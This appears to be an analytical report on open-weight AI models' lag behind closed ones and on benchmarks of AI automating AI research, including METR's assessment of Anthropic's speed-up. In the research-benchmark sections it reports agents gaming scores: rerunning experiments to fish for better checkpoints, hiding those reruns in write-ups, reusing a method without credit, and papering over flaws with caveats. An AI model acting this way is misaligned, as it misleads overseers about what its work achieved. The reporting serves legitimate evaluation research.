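It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, it peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's average, however, rose slightly. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months. If its trends for open and closed models both continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but this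 forecast is uncertain because a single release can change the lag by months. Comparisons over long periods are also difficult because tests go out of date as models master them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares open and closed models one era at a time, using benchmarks that mattered in each.

### Where Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro stand

Kimi K3 ranked second on the testing company Vals AI's index and third on the Intelligence Index when it launched in July 2026, according to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models. Interconnects called it a true frontier model and estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed estimate of six to nine.

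A week after K3's launch, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like, while the strongest models managed it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the strongest models to between steps 28 and 29.

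K3's results show that a model can rank third overall and still be far behind in a particular skill, so a general rank is not a reliable measure of a specific ability. The Decoder suggests distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as a possible reason for the gap, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has narrowed that gap. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, on three new simulated networks. No earlier open-weight model had done as well, though neither model completed the hardest network. When its weights came out, Kimi trailed by about five months on this test, compared with 64 days on the Progress Index. AISI concludes that the lag in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July, even though public models have become much more capable.

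Point gaps don't show which figure is better, because each index has its own scale. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Progress Index. K3.1 Pro trailed by 11 to 12 points on another Artificial Analysis index. Neither gap means much until someone works out how long the closed models took to gain that many points.

### Models that outsiders cannot date

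Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models already on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason.

Claude Mythos Preview gives a rare view of this hidden part of the gap. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. CAISI tested it alongside models that anyone could use:

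| Test | Mythos Preview (restricted) | GPT-5.5 (on sale) | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% | 21% |
| PortBench | 80% | 78% | 42% |

A comparison limited to models on sale can understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier, and by much more for some skills than for others. The restricted model was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits, so leaving it out would have hidden almost half of GLM-5.2's gap on that skill, but very little of its gap at rewriting programs.

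The gap can also close quickly. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next open-weight model was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. This was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for the same Z.ai model on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

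The public at least knew that Mythos Preview existed. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Outsiders can't calculate how many months this adds to the open-weight lag without knowing when the companies finished training those models. But if a laboratory had a model of Fable 5.1's ability for three months before selling it, K3.1 Pro's lag on December 3 would have been about six months instead of three.

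Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, but the public cannot download them. Premise 2 therefore requires comparing published weights with everything the closed laboratories have. If AI is already speeding up research inside those laboratories, unreleased models may be responsible for some of the speedup, and the usual lag figures do not show how far the public is from having the same help.

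### What a general index can show about research ability

An open-weight model that was years behind the best closed models on a general index of coding, mathematics and science would be very unlikely to match them at AI research. The measured lags are far too short to rule out such a match.

Epoch's index also allows a rough estimate of how much the gap matters for research. Cunningham and colleagues' upper figure is 9% more research effort per point, so the 8-point gap of early 2026 would amount to at most a factor of two in research effort. At the 15% per point that a self-sustaining loop would need, it would amount to a factor of about three. Those rates come from a period when closed laboratories had large staffs and many chips, so the factors describe what such a laboratory might lose by switching to the best open-weight model, not what a small group would gain by downloading it.

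An index also does not show which abilities a model lacks. Its score is an average, so excellent answers to short questions can offset poor performance on long projects. In a research project, strength in one skill does not make up for weakness in another. An agent that writes good code but cannot tell whether an experiment worked will still need a person to check the results.

Open-weight models tend to do relatively badly on PortBench and the long simulated attacks, the tests that most resemble research engineering. In AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If it lacked the ability to carry out a long plan, that weakness would probably affect AI research too, and the lag there would be longer than the general indices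 suggest. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so the result is only a reason to expect a longer lag, and confirming it would take tests of AI research itself.

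## How well models do AI research when tested

A model can do some research tasks well and others badly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks in six categories. (O\*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks.) Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together. At 4, AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt.

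The tests mostly cover the middle of the research cycle: thinking of a change to a model or its training, writing the code, running small experiments and deciding which result to keep. One of the six categories in the list is running things, such as rescuing training runs that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to customers. A test that gives an agent a few chips in a sandbox can't measure most of that work. Nor can it measure whether the agent could coordinate five projects at once, one of Epoch AI's examples of what benchmarks miss.

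A loop may not need every task on the list. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share results another way.

Models also do much better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones. A task is checkable if an automatic procedure can score the result, for example by measuring how fast a piece of code runs. It is open-ended if judging the result takes expertise, or if the researcher first has to work out what would count as success. Nearly all the comparisons of open-weight and closed models come from checkable tasks.

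### Improving a number

Most tests give an agent (a model working on its own inside a scaffold) a working program and a number to improve. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, a public contest, contestants train a small language model of 124 million parameters to a set accuracy in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 attempts by 18 models. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips, no internet access and a starting program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps. To claim an improvement, an agent had to run its program eight times and beat the target on average, by a margin that luck alone would produce about one time in a thousand.

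| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% |
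| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Kimi K3 came third, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Moonshot AI had ranked above it in general ability. But the results are noisy. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the ten-step gap between K3 and Opus 5 is weak evidence of a difference in ability. K3 also did 44 steps better in Prime Intellect's scaffold than in Moonshot AI's own. GLM-5.3, which is newer than GLM-5.2, never set a valid record. The 204-step gap between K3 and Fable 5 is harder to attribute to chance, although Fable 5's best run was also longer, lasting 8.7 days compared with 3.6 for K3's.

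K3 made more than half of its improvement after the first day, which is some evidence that open-weight models can keep a long project going. GLM-5.2's stalled attack in AISI's hacking test raised doubts about whether they could.

Nearly all of the models found the same good ideas, but the stronger models were better at running experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or after their own bug had crashed the program. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried old ideas when the rest of the program had changed. K3, for instance, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a later change made them useless. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The winning techniques all resembled published ones, so the speedrun probably measures, in part, how well a model remembers and combines ideas from the literature.

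K3 did less well on Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), where it ranked 17th of 27 models in October. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a common name for AI that improves AI. The index has four tasks:

- compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia as far as possible, in 24 hours with one H100 chip;
- improve a program that trains a small language model, also in 24 hours with one H100;
- improve the scaffold of an AI judge that grades web applications, in 12 hours;
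- post-train a Qwen model (that is, train an existing model further) to answer financial research questions, in 30 hours with 16 chips.

| Task | Start | Reference | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, bits per byte (lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Language-model training, bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.37 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
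| AI judge, agreement with human graders | 50% | 93.6% | 78.7% | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| Post-training, correct answers | 35.4% | 59.4% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 33.6% |

The references are a published compressor, a published language model, the best agreement between two human graders, and the score of another company's model. On language-model training, both open-weight models came very close to Claude Fable 5 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol. They did worst on post-training. K3 trained several versions of the Qwen model, but each did worse than the original, so it submitted the original unchanged. GLM-5.3 submitted a model slightly worse than the one it started with. Only seven of the 27 models improved on the original, and all seven were closed.

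The post-training result matters more for premise 2 than the overall ranking does, because somebody who wanted to strengthen a public model would ask an agent to do this kind of work. The closed models did not do it well either; the best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 44.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so another attempt might have gone differently.

Open-weight models were much cheaper to run. Vals AI's listed costs for the four tasks total $247 for GLM-5.3 and $1,536 for Fable 5.2, so a group could make about six attempts with GLM-5.3 for the price of one with Fable 5.2. On tasks where it can check the results, it could keep the best attempt. Both this index and the speedrun predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so they probably understate what the best public model can now do.

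### How far from perfect

A newer and broader test puts even the best closed models a long way from the maximum. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, including the choice of training data, the design of architectures and the building of evaluators. About 60 AI researchers contributed. An agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100, or the equivalent, and a hidden test then scores its submission:

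score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 71%. Each model attempts every task three times, and results worse than the baseline count against it.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 27.4%, and three models scored around 25%: GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. All five are closed, so any open-weight models among the other eight tested scored lower. On tasks about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and tried to take shortcuts. They conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and hypothesise that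 a model would need, at a minimum, to be proficient at these tasks to achieve it.

The conclusion is plausible, but 29.7% doesn't mean that AI can do 29.7% of the research. The top of the scale is theoretical perfection, which may be unattainable, and the scale doesn't show what a human researcher would achieve with the same 12 hours of computing. On some tasks, perfection means zero loss, or no prediction error. A language model can't achieve that because language can't be predicted perfectly.

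A score depends heavily on what counts as the maximum. On Vals AI's language-model task, Fable 5.2 reduced the error from 1.37 to 0.82 bits per byte, which is 40% of the way to zero but 71% of the way to 0.6, the value Vals AI treats as the theoretical best. The 6.2% ceiling on pretraining could therefore come partly from the scoring scale. The scores are more useful for comparing models, and by that measure progress is quick. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released shortly before.

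Companies also test their own models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal evaluation of self-improvement, according to The Decoder. Outsiders cannot compare K3 with these closed models on that evaluation. Some of the companies' tests are also small. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI has run a version of the speedrun on one H100 for less than a day, and that Anthropic has had its models optimise a small model on a machine without accelerators.

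METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, covers software work relevant to research but has become hard to measure. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the possible figures as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. Mozilla's trend lines put closed models ahead of open-weight ones by a factor of only about 1.74, so the treatment of cheating could easily matter more than the difference between the two groups.

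### Tuning and inventing

An agent can improve its score by tuning a known method or by finding a better one, and it is hard to tell which from the final score. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent may change only one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimiser. The agent sees the code of at least three strong human methods and has to beat them in at least three different settings. It gets 20 actions, at most three of which can be tests.

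On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The human average is 42.6 rather than 50 because the best method on one measure is often not the best on another. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, GPT-5.4 27.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 26.3. On the 18 tasks about language models, however, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 41.1, ahead of Opus 4.6 (35.0) and GPT-5.4 (34.7) and close to the human methods (43.7). Those tasks are more relevant to a feedback loop than the ones about robotics or weather forecasting.

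The standard is demanding because the human methods are the ones that held up over years of work by whole research communities, while the agents had three tests. All of these models are also now several generations old. The findings about how the agents worked are more lasting. The weaker models scored higher when Lyu and colleagues asked for engineering improvements than when they asked for new methods, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well at both. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined the methods they had been shown. DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to search through settings and present the result as a discovery.

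Giving agents more computation helped on the easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder task, agents never matched the best human method, even with more attempts. Lyu and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search and a technique that trains the model on the results of its experiments. Both maintained or raised scores in the settings the agent could see but lowered them in a hidden one.

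In another experiment, agents could divide a fixed computing budget among small and large trial runs, as laboratory researchers do. Of five models, only GPT-5.4 benefited from this freedom. It used little of the budget, while Opus 4.6 used much more and did worse.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) looks at the same distinction in ten real research repositories, each containing an algorithm for training or modifying a model. The agent has four hours with one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the algorithm, and the evaluators then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours, according to *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The repository's original algorithm scores 0.1 and the theoretical optimum scores 1.

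The average score was 0.166, about a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm to the optimum, and the best system reached 0.250. Claude Opus 5 was the strongest model overall, and Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model of the six tested. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as its length or step size, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by rewriting the objective, and averaged 0.226.

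Agents rarely attempted the more valuable kind of change unless they could reason at length. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of agents that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the median number of tests an agent ran in its four hours rose from 4 to 16. This explains only part of the difference between 0.126 and 0.226, because agents that reasoned for longer were probably better at everything else too. Users of public models can also pay for more reasoning. But even at the highest setting, agents got only about a tenth of the way to the optimum, and *AI4AI-Bench* attributes most of their success to recovering a competent standard method.

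Designing scaffolds is also difficult for models. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a model must write an agent program that performs well on a hidden test. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the human-made baseline, and 4 of those 5 used proprietary models, according to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*.

### Finding something new

Testing whether a model can invent a method is hard when it may have already read the answer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided this problem by choosing a recent method that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 chip-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. The task was to find a new method that worked as well as SDPO, though it did not have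 to be SDPO itself.

Neither agent's method came close to matching SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 35% of it on a generous reading, but made training much slower. At equal training time, and excluding gains that broke the terms of the task, it gave 15%. The method also seems to have been a copy of older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

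Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

One method is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and SDPO was a success picked from many human projects, most of which presumably achieved less. An average human researcher with 3,000 chip-hours might also fail to match it. Still, Fable 5 made no progress here, while in the speedrun it closed 82% of the gap to the human record. A program could score the results of both tasks, but published ideas were enough to do well in the speedrun.

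### Research without a score

Much research has no agreed score. In the FrontierML benchmark of November 2026, agents had 12 hours with H100 chips and had to devise their own experiments and ways of measuring success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models fell short of the target.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a way closer to how researchers actually work. In what the paper calls a shadow evaluation, agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents wrote. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. According to the trade publication R&D World, the main agents ran on Claude Opus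 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips and the open web.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the same team for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes what went wrong. The agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they added caveats to the text instead of doing better experiments. Both stopped with more than half the model budget unspent and hours left.

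A separate run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in a different scaffold had the same failures, which makes it less likely that they were specific to one model. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team is also well known for doubting that AI progress will be explosive, which it discusses as a possible source of bias. A better scaffold might also fix some of the failures, such as leaving most of the budget unspent.

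### Whether a loop needs open-ended research

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 attempts to build self-improving AI and finds that 69% of them aim at a target that a machine can check, such as software tests or a multiple-choice answer key. If work on such targets is enough to drive a feedback loop, models' weakness at open-ended research may not matter much.

The ability to improve measurable results could plausibly be enough to start a feedback loop, because a lot of AI progress consists of improving numbers, such as the computation needed to train a model to a given accuracy or the cost of running it. An agent with poor judgement can compensate by trying many more ideas, as long as a program reliably rejects the bad ones. The agent may not have to invent anything either. The best submissions to Vals AI's language-model task used known techniques and beat a published result from 2019 with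 30 minutes of training on one H100, while the original model took 175 hours on an older chip. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much a developer can gain by combining known techniques. The developer could then use the savings to train a larger model that is also better at open-ended work.

AI as Normal Technology takes the opposite view. It expects agents to speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress, because the remaining work would limit the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, the strength of that limit depends on what share of research is checkable, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's list could help, but someone would still have to establish how long each task takes and which tasks a loop doesn't need.

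Some results are easy to score but take a lot of compute to obtain. Some methods help small models and do nothing for large ones, so the decisive test of a new pretraining method is a large training run. Lyu and colleagues call the resulting challenge "scalable discovery under unscalable verification". Trying thousands of ideas is feasible when each trial takes a minute, but not when each takes a month on thousands of chips. Somebody then has to judge which small-scale results are likely to hold up, and agents lacked that kind of judgement in the budget experiment. Scores can also be misleading when an agent optimizes hard for them, as the hidden settings in MLS-Bench and the reruns in Owen and Bye's test both showed.

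Automating checkable work could probably speed up AI research for a time, especially in a laboratory where human researchers supply the judgement. It seems less likely to sustain an intelligence explosion by itself, unless the gains also produce models that are much better at open-ended research. Such models could arrive fairly quickly, since these tests are new and scores have been rising fast on the ones that have been repeated.

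Public models look more dangerous if a feedback loop needs only checkable work. K3 narrowed the speedrun gap by nearly two-thirds as much as the best closed model did, and its owner can run it as often as the available chips allow. If a loop also needs open-ended research, the closed models of summer 2026 were not yet good enough to drive one alone. Neither Owen and Bye nor Kirgis and colleagues reported results for an open-weight model, but there is little reason to expect K3 would have succeeded where Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

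## How much AI speeds up research inside the leading laboratories

Benchmark scores do not show how much AI speeds up a laboratory's work. A model may save researchers days of coding even if it cannot invent a training method, and success in a speedrun may do little to shorten the month-long training run that decides whether an idea works. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published several measures of its own and let METR examine its internal records in the autumn of 2026.

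### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

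Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, roughly those whose results can be checked. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier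 figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which also makes the later pace look faster. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the data also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A one-time jump is less likely to explain everything, because the unreleased models' scores continue the faster trend. A real acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

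METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, compared with 2 times with it. The research speed-up from AI would then be

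2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

If the total were 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, the same calculation would give about 1.2 or 2.1.

Most of this gain comes from AI helping people. Another researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs of it doing so. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

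Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. It said this information could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot see almost all of the evidence behind METR's 80% figure. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

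Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low figure. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. METR's expectations probably did not push the estimate up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

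### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 in its warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version that took effect in July sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs.

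In April 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up of its research from AI was "well short of" a doubling. Its August risk report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic held this rating with noticeably less conviction than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

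METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

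METR has the better argument about the wording. Reasonable choices of analysis move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, so no available method can tell 1.97 from 2, and "not yet" implied a precision that Anthropic did not have. Soon afterwards, in an early November share prospectus, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said that it had. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this decision rests on the models Anthropic expects to build and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. On November 9, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

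This threshold differs from the automation threshold in premise 1, which requires AI to keep increasing the pace of progress. METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress, and the evidence doesn't yet show whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra notes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Why other measures give much larger numbers

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. People voted with emoji, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Earlier self-reports were lower. *wunan's Shortform* cites a median speedup of 2 times and a mean above 3 times among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. By March 2026, the median in Anthropic's own survey was 4 times.

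Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why even a fourfold gain, taken literally, is a strong claim. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having technical staff who, without AI, worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The post calls a true gain of that size very unlikely.

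People tend to report how much faster they do a task, which can be much more than the gain in the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. But if the display was barely worth having, the researcher has not gained a week of useful research. METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2.

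Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

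That experiment used tools from early 2025. Newer experiments are harder to interpret because they need programmers to do some tasks without AI for comparison, and many are reluctant to do so. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the experiment's estimate is likely to be too low.

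Code output is easier to count than value. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company reports that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per person as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what eightfold code output might mean for research. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, code output rises by a factor M and their other work goes no faster, a standard economic model gives the gain in a researcher's total output as

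U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. U hardly changes if code can replace other work more or less easily than the model assumes, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

The calculation is more sensitive to whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote about 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though that ratio is very uncertain. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a factor of 4.4 and lowers Kwa's estimate of the gain to about 2. AI also makes it tempting to write programs that nobody needs. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

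That figure measures researchers' output, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt in which the pace of research grows with labour to the power 0.55. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires about a 3.5-fold increase.

Cotra does the same kind of calculation in reverse and gets a much larger gain in labour productivity. AI models improve partly because developers train them with more compute, and Anthropic's training compute has not been growing faster than before. To double overall progress, developers would therefore have to find better methods perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding them, labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive, because doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it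 takes nine. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

So the 12-fold gain in the staff polls and the doubling in METR's assessment could both be roughly right. But their agreement is weak evidence for either, because Cotra's answer could easily be off by a factor of two and the polls were very informal.

Anthropic's measure from September, the share of its AI research that AI performs, also can't establish how much AI speeds up research, because AI could do a large share of the work without making progress faster. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's internal data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

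### What this implies for public models

If today's best open-weight model matches the one Anthropic's staff used in some earlier month, then Anthropic's speed-up in that month is a rough guide to how much the open-weight model could speed up a similar laboratory now. Kwa's figures for code output can be used to estimate Anthropic's speed-up at different dates. In the table, researchers' output is the square root of the increase in code, and the pace of research is that output raised to the power of 0.55. The last column first divides the increase in code by 1.83, in case AI writes more code for the same result.

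| Period | Code per person | Researchers' output | Pace of research | Pace if AI code is wordier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| April to June 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.5× |

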